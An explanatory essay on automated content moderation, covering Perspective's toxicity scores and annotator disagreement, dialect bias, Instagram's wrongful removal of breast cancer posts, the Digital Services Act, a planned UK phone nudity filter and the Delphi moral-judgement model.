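For the main toxicity model, Jigsaw showed each comment, without the surrounding conversation, to at least ten workers on a crowdsourcing platform. Rieder and Skop report that the workers rated it on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and that Jigsaw merged their answers into one label. The training data grew over time. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the model that learned from 38 million labelled records.

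Perspective grew out of a joint project with the Wikimedia Foundation. As part of that project, *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) compared two ways of combining people's answers about whether a comment contained a personal attack. At least ten people judged each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. If seven out of ten said yes, the majority label was yes and the proportional label was 0.7. A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most annotators would call a comment an attack, while one trained on proportional labels estimates the share of annotators who would. With a large group of annotators, a comment that 60% of people consider an attack should score close to 1 in the majority model but about 0.6 in the proportional one.

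Models predicted even the majority's verdict better with proportional labels. The usual measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the best model design, ROC AUC rose from 0.959 with majority labels to 0.966 with proportional ones.

The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was no higher even though workers had to pass a test first and the researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That is a sensible way to get consistent data, but the wording that produces the most agreement may not be the one that best captures what a personal attack is.

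Jigsaw's toxicity scores estimated the proportion of readers who would call a comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that when seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% chance that an individual reader will agree. The score was therefore a prediction about readers' reactions, which is the weakest of the uses Feinberg found for the word "obscene".

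Even so, a score of 0.9 did not reliably mean that nine in ten readers would find a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 in that collection are toxic. Since half the collection is toxic, toxic comments get that score nine times as often as harmless ones do. Wulczyn and colleagues found that roughly 1% of comments in a random sample from Wikipedia were attacks. On a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, the toxic share of comments scoring 0.9 would be only (0.01 × 9) / (0.01 × 9 + 0.99), or about 8%.

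### Who chose the threshold

Jigsaw let its customers choose the threshold. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, the instructions for an add-on to a commenting system for news sites, gives a default of 0.8, above which the software rejects a comment. Publishers could change the number, but those that kept it in effect let a programmer elsewhere decide how much risk of silencing their readers was acceptable.

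Jigsaw warned on its research page, Conversation AI, that the models "make too many errors" for automated moderation and suggested using them to help moderators choose what to review. Andrew Losowsky, the head of Coral, told Rieder and Skop that his team also wanted the software to assist human moderators, and to warn commenters so they could reword their comments.

The same threshold could also have a different effect over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always telling its users. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers using a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with abuse. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A newspaper with a fixed threshold might likewise have become more lenient without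 any editor deciding it should.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five annotators label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. They are unanimous about 60 and split three to two on the other 40. If the majority's answer counts as the correct label, a classifier that matches the majority on every comment has an accuracy of 100%. But it contradicts two annotators on each of the 40 contested comments, which is 80 of the 500 individual judgements, or 16%. No classifier that gives one answer per comment could contradict fewer judgements, because siding with the minority would contradict three annotators instead of two.

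The majority labels don't show which comments were contested or who was outvoted. If the 80 dissenting votes are spread evenly, each annotator disagrees with the classifier on 16 comments, which they might all regard as fair. If the same two people dissent every time, the classifier agrees with three annotators on every comment but disagrees with the other two on 40 of the 100. Both cases produce the same labels and 100% accuracy.

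Proportional labels preserve part of this information, because a three-to-two split becomes 0.6 or 0.4, but they don't record who was in the minority. Once a website applies a threshold, the comment either stays up or comes down, and the minority is overruled just as it would be by a vote.

Disagreement also tends to concentrate on the comments a filter is meant to catch. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) discusses a collection of 24,000 tweets for which the crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement between annotators. Most of the tweets, however, were plainly not hate speech. A majority of annotators found hate speech in 5% of them, and all the annotators did in only 1.3%, so roughly three-quarters of the tweets that the majority considered hateful had at least one dissenter.

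### Identity, dialect and race

Perspective's best-known mistakes involved people describing themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%. Most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to treat the identity terms themselves as a sign of toxicity. Careless annotators were apparently not to blame, since Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, part of a machine learning course, reports that Jigsaw had audited the labels for accuracy. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw's remedy was to add harmless Wikipedia articles that contained the same identity terms.

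Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a problem in how crowd workers had labelled two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, for offensive, abusive or hateful language. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in what they called white-aligned English. Tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

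They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). But among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of the others. Both results are possible because annotators had marked most tweets in the collection as offensive, so a classifier that labels nearly everything in one dialect offensive will usually match their labels. In the larger collection, the equivalent rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

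Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in one dialect were not, on average, more offensive than tweets in another, and admitted that testing this would take a deep understanding of the norms involved. But they also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the assumption. They gave a sample of 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of workers. A control group saw only the text, a second group also saw the likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the control group's answers were that the tweet could definitely offend someone. That fell to 33.1% in the group shown the dialect and 30.1% in the group encouraged to consider race.

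The researchers acknowledge that some of these workers may have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced, and three-quarters of the workers were white. Still, every group read the same tweets, so a label that seemed to describe the text depended partly on what the annotator knew about the speaker. Perspective did not have that information. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

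### Counting every annotator

Gordon and colleagues set out to measure how well a classifier would perform if each annotator's opinion counted. Because annotators misread questions, click the wrong button and sometimes contradict themselves, the researchers defined a person's "primary label" for a comment as the answer that person would give most often if asked about it many times. They estimated how often an answer differs from the primary label using data sets that repeat questions to check that workers are paying attention. They used that rate to remove the noise statistically, and then compared each of the classifier's decisions with every annotator's primary label instead of with the majority's.

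Classifiers had reached a reported ROC AUC of 0.95 on Jigsaw's toxicity task. After correction for disagreement among annotators, even an imaginary classifier that reproduced every merged label scored only 0.73, so a better model could not have closed the gap. The same correction barely changed the results for recognising objects in photographs, where people who look carefully nearly always agree.

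Experience and identity account for some of the remaining differences. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ participants, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Jigsaw lists similar research of its own, in which raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity. The DICES dataset, which Google researchers released in 2023, extended this work to conversations with chatbots. It contains safety ratings from dozens of people for each conversation, along with their gender, age and ethnicity, so that researchers can compare groups and not only look at the average rating.

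### Error, wording and values

These studies describe at least three reasons annotators' labels may differ: someone made a mistake, the question was ambiguous, or people hold different values. The three can look identical in a table of labels, but more careful work on the same task removes only the mistakes.

If the five annotators really agreed about every comment and each made a random mistake one time in ten, we would expect about 59 unanimous votes out of 100 comments, 33 splits of four to one and 8 of three to two. When random mistakes cause a split, usually only one person disagrees with the rest, so 40 splits of three to two and none of four to one would be very hard to explain by carelessness. Where random mistakes are the problem, extra annotators will make the majority vote more reliable.

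More votes don't help when most annotators make the same mistake. Someone who doesn't know a speaker's dialect may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, and if nine out of ten annotators don't know the dialect, the majority label will be wrong despite high agreement. Better labelling can still fix this error, by choosing annotators who understand the speakers or by giving them more information.

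Ambiguous wording can make workers disagree even when nobody has misread the question. Sap and colleagues asked their workers whether a tweet was offensive to them and, separately, whether it could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, the control group answered the first question with a definite yes 26.9% of the time and the second 42.5% of the time. If the workers had been asked only "Is this offensive?", each would have had to pick one of these meanings, and careful workers could have given opposite answers. Somebody has to choose the question, and that choice changes the standard the filter applies.

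People who understand both the comment and the question can still disagree because their values differ. One person thinks a savage joke about a politician is part of democratic life, and another thinks it drives decent people out of politics. Extra annotators only measure the split more precisely. If 60% of the public finds the joke toxic, using a thousand annotators instead of five reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 22 percentage points to about 1.5, but the other 40% still disagree. In the opinion column *The algorithm that hates for our own good*, Mahr (2025) asks the builders of moderation systems to accept that some errors are "moral, not statistical".

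In practice it is hard to tell ambiguity from a conflict of values. Gordon and colleagues' method removes inconsistency, but an annotator who interprets a vague question in the same unusual way every time still looks like someone with a firm opinion. The 0.73 therefore reflects how much stable disagreement there was, but not how much of it a clearer question would have resolved.

### Clearer rules, modelled annotators and juries

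The most obvious remedy for the disagreement is a clearer definition. This assumes that the disagreement comes from the wording, or that whoever writes the definition is entitled to decide for everyone else. A newspaper probably is entitled to ban swearing in its comment section. But a definition may not produce agreement, because people can disagree about the words in it, such as "degrading". Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree.

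Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) took another approach, training models to predict each annotator's labels without merging them first. Across seven yes-or-no labelling tasks, this worked at least as well as merging the labels. Its uncertainty estimates also tracked the actual disagreement more closely than those of older methods, so a website could use them to send contested comments to a person. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites other work in which preserving disagreement improved models and brought out minority opinions. The approach assumes that a person's past labels reveal a stable view that will carry over to new comments. The website must also still decide what to do when the predicted labels differ.

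*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator make that decision. Its system learns to predict how individual annotators would label a comment. The operator then specifies a jury, for instance by choosing how many of its members should be women or Black, and the system combines the jurors' predicted answers. In ordinary training, the jury is implicitly whoever happened to label the data. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that content moderators who tried the system chose more diverse juries than this implicit one, and that 14% of decisions about toxicity changed.

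The example of the 100 comments shows how much power this gives the operator. Suppose the same two annotators dissented on all 40 contested comments, and the operator now chooses a jury with three members who think as they do and two who think like the old majority. All 40 verdicts reverse, although no annotator has changed their mind and the predictions are as accurate as before. A jury is a fair remedy only if the operator has a good reason for its choice of members. Courts have rules about who may serve, and lawyers on both sides can object to a juror. But an operator who doesn't like the result can pick another jury, so it would help if the jury's composition were public.

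Jury learning also assumes that an annotator's background is a reasonable guide to their judgement. The system models individuals, so it need not assume that all women or all Black people think alike. But if a small group supplied few annotators, the system will make poor predictions for comments about that group, however many jury seats the operator reserves for its members.

### Language models as annotators

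Human annotators are slow and expensive, so researchers now also use language models to label text. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) relabelled offensive language under prescriptive instructions, which tell annotators what rule to apply. The original data sets had used descriptive instructions, which ask for the annotator's own view. People and language models agreed with each other more under the prescriptive instructions. Hou concluded that language models can be an effective alternative when professional annotators are unavailable.

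That is good evidence that a model can follow a clear rule much as a person would, but much weaker evidence that the labels are right. If the rule were that every swear word is offensive, a person and a model could agree perfectly and still reproduce the bias that Sap and colleagues found. Asking the same model ten times also doesn't replace asking ten annotators. The model's answers may vary, but the variation comes from how it generates text, so a 7–3 split among them doesn't mean that readers would split 7–3.

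Researchers had used Perspective as an automatic annotator for years, so its mistakes could affect other systems. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 that used it to evaluate language models or test them for abuse. Some projects also used its scores both to train new classifiers and to test them. If Perspective wrongly removed harmless African American English from the training data, the resulting model would be trained on less of the dialect, and a test that relied on Perspective would give the model a better score for avoiding it. Comparing Perspective's scores with independent human labels could reveal the mistake.

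Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. They also want the scores of any successor to Perspective to reflect how much people agree rather than how confident the model is. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions, so that others can at least see which rule it applied.

### After Perspective

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and is not helping customers move to another service. No single service has taken Perspective's place. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, advises forum owners to switch to general language models.

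The specialised alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues examined share many of Perspective's problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its thirteen categories are fixed, and the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, instead let the operator define toxicity in a written policy. A forum owner who wants to remove rude comments only when they are likely to drive someone away can now write that policy. But Hartmann and colleagues warn that operators track changes to these policies no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model.

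## Instagram's nudity filter and the breast cancer post

A written policy is of little use if the software that enforces it can't apply its exceptions. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. The picture was pink, for the international "Pink October" campaign, and contained eight photographs of symptoms with labels such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post before anyone at the company had looked at it.

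Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, banned pictures of uncovered female nipples. But the ban had exceptions for health, and the written rule gave "breast cancer awareness" as an example. The user appealed to the company and then to the Oversight Board, a body Facebook created to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations do not. After the Board took the case, Facebook restored the post in early December and called the removal a mistake. By then the October campaign was over. According to the Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the company learned of the mistake only because the Board had picked the case.

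### How a nudity classifier works

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. In a convolutional neural network, the usual design for this work at the time, small grids of weights slide across the picture and produce a strong response wherever the pixels match a pattern. The first layers detect edges and patches of colour, later layers combine these into textures and shapes, and the last layer turns a weighted total of the results into a score. The weights are set by training on pictures that reviewers have labelled, so nobody writes a description of a nipple for the network.

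A simplified version of the filter's last step shows how an exception can get lost. Suppose the earlier layers have worked out whether a picture contains a nipple and whether it contains the words "breast cancer". The last layer starts from −2, adds 4 for the nipple and subtracts 2 for the words. It converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A nipple alone gives *z* = 2 and a score of 0.88, while a nipple with the words gives *z* = 0 and a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes the first picture and leaves the second. If people who post pornography start writing "breast cancer" on it, the words become weaker evidence that a picture is acceptable, and retraining might cut the deduction from 2 to 0.5. A breast cancer awareness picture that shows a nipple would then have *z* = 1.5 and a score of 0.82, so the filter would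 remove it.

Something like this may have happened in Brazil. The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the picture. Meta denied this in its reply, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said that its models took account of text in pictures, but that it couldn't exempt every post containing "breast cancer" because people had used such phrases to get past the models. It also said that breast cancer posts were very rare compared with nudity that broke the rules, which left the models with few examples to learn from.

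Rarity matters because training usually optimizes for average accuracy. If a training set had 1,000,000 violating pictures and 1,000 awareness posts, getting every awareness post wrong would lower a model's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Developers can give errors on the rare group more weight or collect more examples of it. Meta promised to sample more training data.

If Meta's account is right, the filter would have removed the post even if it had been better at reading Portuguese. An awareness poster and pornography with a misleading caption differ in purpose. Anyone who looked at this post's eight labelled photographs could have worked out its purpose. But the evidence of purpose is often outside the picture, in the caption, the account's history or the woman's consent, and a program that receives only the pixels can't use it.

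Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found the same weakness across the field. Classifiers could detect clear nudity, blood or a particular object fairly well, but they could not judge whether nudity was part of a work of art or of abuse. Facebook was already developing models that analysed a post's words and pictures together, for instance to tell whether a "full batch" of "special treats" meant cakes or drugs. The review described such methods as being at a very early stage. That assessment is now out of date, since general-purpose AI models can read the labels on a poster, describe the photographs and conclude that the poster is medical.

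Meta's enforcement has not kept up with what the technology can do. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more posts about breast cancer, published by users in eleven countries in October and November 2024. Six included drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four told the stories of people with the disease. Meta had removed all 15, although its exceptions allowed them, and restored them when the Board asked about them. The decision doesn't specify whether software or reviewers were responsible, so it is not a test of the classifier. But four years after the Brazilian case, Meta was still removing similar posts in the month when they were most useful.

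### Whether the method matters

Facebook had asked the Board to drop the Brazilian case because the post was back up. It also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether a program or a person had reached it. This argument has some merit, since a wrongful removal is wrong whoever makes it, and the user would have missed the campaign either way.

The Board replied that when software both finds and removes a post, the policy is effectively whatever the code does. The written exception protected nobody if the classifier couldn't apply it and no person had to review the post. Facebook did not tell users when software had made the decision. It also did not promise that a person would read an appeal, partly because the pandemic had reduced its staff. The notice to the Brazilian user cited Instagram's own guidelines, which allowed photographs of mastectomy scars but did not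 mention breast cancer awareness. The user would have concluded from that notice that the post was forbidden.

The Board also applied a test from human rights law, under which a restriction on expression needs clear rules, a legitimate aim, and means that are necessary and proportionate. The removal failed on clarity because Facebook's and Instagram's rules were inconsistent, and on proportionality because there was no good reason to take down useful medical information.

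Facebook had given two legitimate reasons for restricting nudity: some users "may be sensitive" to it, and the restriction helped to stop child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent. In Feinberg's terms, the first reason is about offence and the second about harm. The Board pointed out that Facebook already banned the harmful pictures under separate rules, and told it to use those rules instead of over-enforcing the one on adult nudity. Since separate rules cover the harmful pictures, the case for removing consensual adult nudity rests mostly on offence.

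The Board accepted that platforms need software to find posts that may break the rules, and that fast automatic removal may be necessary for child abuse images, where any delay does lasting harm. It objected to relying on software alone when the software had limited ability to interpret context.

Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, told the Board in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that this was not an isolated incident and that the policy itself was at fault, not just one bad classifier.

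### What Meta changed

The Board asked the company to handle text in pictures better, tell users which rule they had broken and whether software had made the decision, and let them appeal to a person. It also wanted the company to regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals and publish how many automated removals reviewers later reversed.

Meta rewrote Instagram's guidelines to allow nipples in pictures about breast cancer, and in July 2021 it improved its detection of text about the disease. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that between 25 February and 27 March 2023 the improved detection helped to send 2,500 posts, about 80 a day, to human reviewers when the system would previously have removed them. The Board's 2025 decision cites another Meta figure of 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April 2023, or about 35 a day. Both figures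 count all the posts sent to reviewers, whether or not the reviewers left them up, and exclude posts that the software still removed by mistake. They are evidence that the change had an effect, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

The system became better at recognising posts where the exception might apply, and it passed them to people. Judging by these figures, the improvement did not depend on software deciding when the exception applied.

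Meta declined to guarantee that a person would review each appeal, saying that reviewers already handled most appeals except when it was short of capacity. The Board considers that Meta never addressed the audit, because the company treated it as part of the recommendation on text in pictures. The Board had already repeated its call for an audit in a case about a post on self-examination, which Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) covers.

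An audit would find mistakes that nobody appeals. If reviewers checked a random sample of 1,000 removals and found 50 wrong, the company could estimate its error rate at 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. But the audit could miss the problem in the Brazilian case. If one removal in a thousand is a breast cancer post, a sample of that size will contain about one. To measure errors on these posts, the auditors would have to search for them and sample them separately.

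### Opacity, fairness and hidden politics

In *Algorithmic content moderation*, published in 2020 before the Board had decided any cases, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach warned that automation could make moderation harder to inspect, complicate questions of fairness, and hide the fact that decisions about speech are political. They distinguished classifiers from programs that only match copies. A matching program computes a short fingerprint of a picture, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that people have already decided to ban. The hashes that platforms use change only slightly when someone crops a picture or adds a watermark, so the program can still find altered copies.

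In the first 24 hours after a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, people uploaded versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times. Matching software blocked about 1.2 million of these before anyone could watch them, which no workforce could have done by hand. Matching also tends to make fewer mistakes than classification because a person has already judged the original, although it can block a copy shared by a journalist along with one shared by a supporter of the attack. A nudity classifier has to classify pictures that nobody has judged before.

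Gorwa and colleagues argued that moderation had always been secretive, and that automation threatened to undo the progress toward openness that years of public pressure had brought. Users often can't tell whether a program took part in a decision, and outside researchers can't inspect the criteria. In the Brazilian case, for example, the Board and Meta gave different explanations of why the classifier had failed, even after a formal inquiry, and nobody outside the company could check which was correct.

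Their argument about fairness applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes, because the classifier must still use one definition of what is offensive, and that definition may burden some groups more than others. Meta's rule treats male and female nipples differently. The Board worried that inaccurate enforcement of such a rule would fall mainly on women. But perfect enforcement would also fall mainly on women, because the software would remove pictures of their bare chests and leave up pictures of men's.

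The worry about politics is unusual because it becomes more serious as the software improves. Somebody had to decide who counts as a terrorist before Facebook could boast of proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, though the figure sounds like a purely technical achievement. The company published figures only for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Gorwa and colleagues compare this with spam filters, which now work so smoothly that hardly anyone asks what makes an email unwanted. The Brazilian case drew 24 public comments, several of which argued that the nudity rules discriminate against women. Nobody would have had a reason to write them if the filter had applied the exception correctly. Even so, the Board's recommendations in this case dealt with the exception and did not address the different treatment of male and female nipples.

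An accurate filter does not necessarily hide the politics of its rule, though. Drivers still argue about a speed limit that cameras enforce perfectly, because the limit is on a sign. Meta's nudity rule was also public, so people could object to it whether or not the software worked. The politics are more likely to be hidden when a rule exists only as labels in a training set, because critics have no text to dispute.

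### Human moderators also make mistakes

Meta told the Board that it typically introduces automated removal only when the software is at least as accurate as its human reviewers, and that it didn't want to imply that reviewers are always right. This is reasonable, since two reviewers may disagree about the same picture, and one reviewer may judge it differently at the end of a long shift. A classifier gives the same picture the same score until someone retrains it.

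Gorwa and colleagues found it strange that Facebook claimed its software could be more accurate than the specialists one would expect to supply the correct answers. But if several people check each training example, a classifier that learns from their combined verdicts may well be more accurate than one person in a hurry.

But "at least as accurate" refers to an average. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95% of nude pictures of every kind, while a classifier correctly judges 98% of ordinary ones but only 20% of breast cancer posts. In a batch of 10,000 pictures that includes 100 breast cancer posts, the reviewers make 500 mistakes and the classifier makes 278. The classifier passes Meta's test, yet it removes 80 of the 100 breast cancer posts, while the reviewers would have removed 5.

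When moderators went home because of the pandemic in 2020, companies relied more on software. Shenkman and colleagues cite *Politico*'s report that removals rose sharply while the tools caught far less of the questionable material. People's online behaviour was also changing, which makes the comparison less reliable, but it does suggest that the reviewers had been contributing something the software couldn't replace.

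The work also harms reviewers' health. Gorwa and colleagues refer to research on moderators' taxing conditions and mental health problems, and note that many are contractors in the Global South. Someone who spends the day looking at murders and child abuse so that others don't have to may be badly hurt by it. That is a strong reason to automate the removal of the worst material, especially copies of pictures that a person has already judged. It is a much weaker reason to automate decisions about breast cancer posts, which are unlikely to harm the people who review them. The Board added that Meta should not carry out the Board's recommendations in ways that harm moderators' health during the pandemic.

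### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union has made some of the Board's requests compulsory. Its Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. A platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons, including the rule and facts behind the decision and whether the platform used automation to find the post or decide on it. The user can then complain to the platform, which must have qualified staff supervise complaints and may not decide them by automation alone. In its reply to the Board, Meta made an exception for shortages of reviewers, but under the Act a shortage would not excuse a platform from involving a person.

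The Act doesn't ensure that the person will decide correctly. Six of the 15 cases in the Board's 2025 decision involved EU countries, where the Act was already in force when Meta removed the posts. Meta reversed those removals only after the Board intervened.

The Act's distinction between finding a post and deciding what to do about it is useful because the companies' statistics have often covered only the finding. In figures that Gorwa and colleagues collected from 2018 and 2019, YouTube said that algorithms had flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism, and Twitter reported 93% for accounts spreading terrorist propaganda. Meta's "proactive rate" is the share of violating content it finds before a user reports it. A person may have made the final decision in any of these cases, and a high rate does not rule out many wrongful removals.

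Platforms remove so much content that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Facebook removed 1.9 million pieces of Islamic State and al-Qaeda content in the first quarter of 2018 and more than 7 million in the second. If one in a thousand of the second-quarter removals was wrong, Facebook made more than 7,000 mistakes in three months, for one kind of content on one platform. Under the Act, online platforms also submit their statements of reasons to a public database, so researchers can distinguish decisions that software made from those where it only found the post, and count each.

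### Nudity detection on phones

The British government wants software to act before a picture reaches a platform. In June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to find ways to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (Nandy, 2026), the culture secretary told Parliament on 8 September that the companies had made significant commitments but had not gone far enough. She promised legislation as soon as possible, without giving a date, and said the government would reconsider if the companies built the protections themselves. Apple had already linked age checks to a feature that stops children receiving or sharing nude images in iMessage and FaceTime. But according to *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026), neither company's system stopped children taking or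 sending such images across the whole device.

The culture department's press release *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (DCMS, 2026) sets out three principles for the planned law. Phones must make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image, both in the camera and in other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default. Adults must prove their age before turning it off.

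Britain is also extending automated detection on platforms. On 16 November the online safety minister, Murray, put codes from the regulator Ofcom before Parliament (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). The codes recommend that platforms match uploads against known child abuse images and use software to detect previously unidentified ones. The second task requires a classifier, whose results are uncertain, but it targets illegal material that seriously harms children, whereas the phone filter would cover every kind of nude image.

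The government's case for the phone filter is also based on harm. Adults and criminal gangs persuade children to send nude pictures of themselves and then blackmail them. A British service that helps children get such pictures taken down received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. The filter would only need to detect nudity, which is what classifiers do best, and have the user's age. It would not need to determine whether a picture was part of a crime.

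The three principles avoid Instagram's difficulty by making no exceptions for medical or educational pictures. The phone might therefore stop a 16-year-old from photographing a rash for a doctor or looking at the Brazilian poster. Parliament could decide that this is a small drawback compared with the benefit of preventing blackmail. If it adds a medical exception instead, the phone will have to classify pictures by their purpose, and blackmailers may teach their victims how to make a picture look medical.

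Stanciuc reports that child safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts object that it means scanning on the device. A phone could run the classifier without sending the picture or the result to anyone, which would be much less intrusive than reporting users to a company or the police. But it would still have to check pictures their owners never meant to share, and a later government could require the same software to look for something else. The rule would also prevent adults who preferred not to prove their age from taking nude photographs with their own phones, even if nobody else would ever see the pictures.

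## Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements

A nudity classifier can estimate whether a picture shows a nipple, but the company using it still has to decide in its policy whether posting the picture is acceptable. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online, a system that appeared to make such judgements itself. Anyone could type in an act and get a short verdict. Delphi answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

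*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi as a model that predicts people's ethical judgements of everyday situations. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries.

### A textbook of everyday verdicts

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million examples that the researchers assembled mainly from four existing collections.

| Collection | Examples | What people had judged |
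|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday acts and rules of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Acts in short stories, with the situation and the person's intention |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, for offensive or lewd content |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut everyday scenarios |

People made fewer judgements than the total suggests, because a program rewrote them in several forms. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and paired each version with the right answer. It also turned descriptions of acts into questions.

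Crowdworkers supplied the judgements. They were mainly educated, white people in the United States, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the work. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) write in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique that appeared within weeks of Delphi's release, that many of the situations came from Reddit. One large source was the forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was in the wrong.

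Delphi's verdicts covered much more than morality. Talat and colleagues point out that it answered "it's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. Jiang and colleagues defend the broad coverage by citing psychologists who deny that any coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. That may be a good reason to study norms and conventions together, but a filter often needs to tell harm from offence. Delphi sometimes preserved this difference by calling it "dangerous" to throw a metal ball and "rude" to throw a meatball, but a filter that acted only on the label "bad" would lose it.

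The posts from Social Bias Frames were already labelled for offensiveness. The researchers rewrote each one as the act of posting it, and labelled the act as bad if the post was offensive. Feinberg would have objected to this step, since he thought a remark could offend people without being morally wrong.

### Scores against the models of the time

The researchers took a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, that had already been trained further on common-sense questions, and trained it on the Norm Bank. Users could describe an act or ask about it ("should I yell at my coworker?"), and Delphi labelled it good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and added a short phrase. They could also enter a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi returned agreement or disagreement, along with a phrase such as "no, women can".

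Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's labels with crowdworkers' labels on examples left out of the training. They also had three crowdworkers judge each phrase in a sample of Delphi's output, and counted a phrase as correct if most of them found it plausible. They mainly compared Delphi with GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, which they tested with no examples in the prompt and with up to 30.

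| System | Acts, three labels | Acts, bad or not bad | Statements, agree or disagree | Phrases judged plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7% | 52.3% | 68.1% | not tested |
| Always the commonest label | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% | not applicable |

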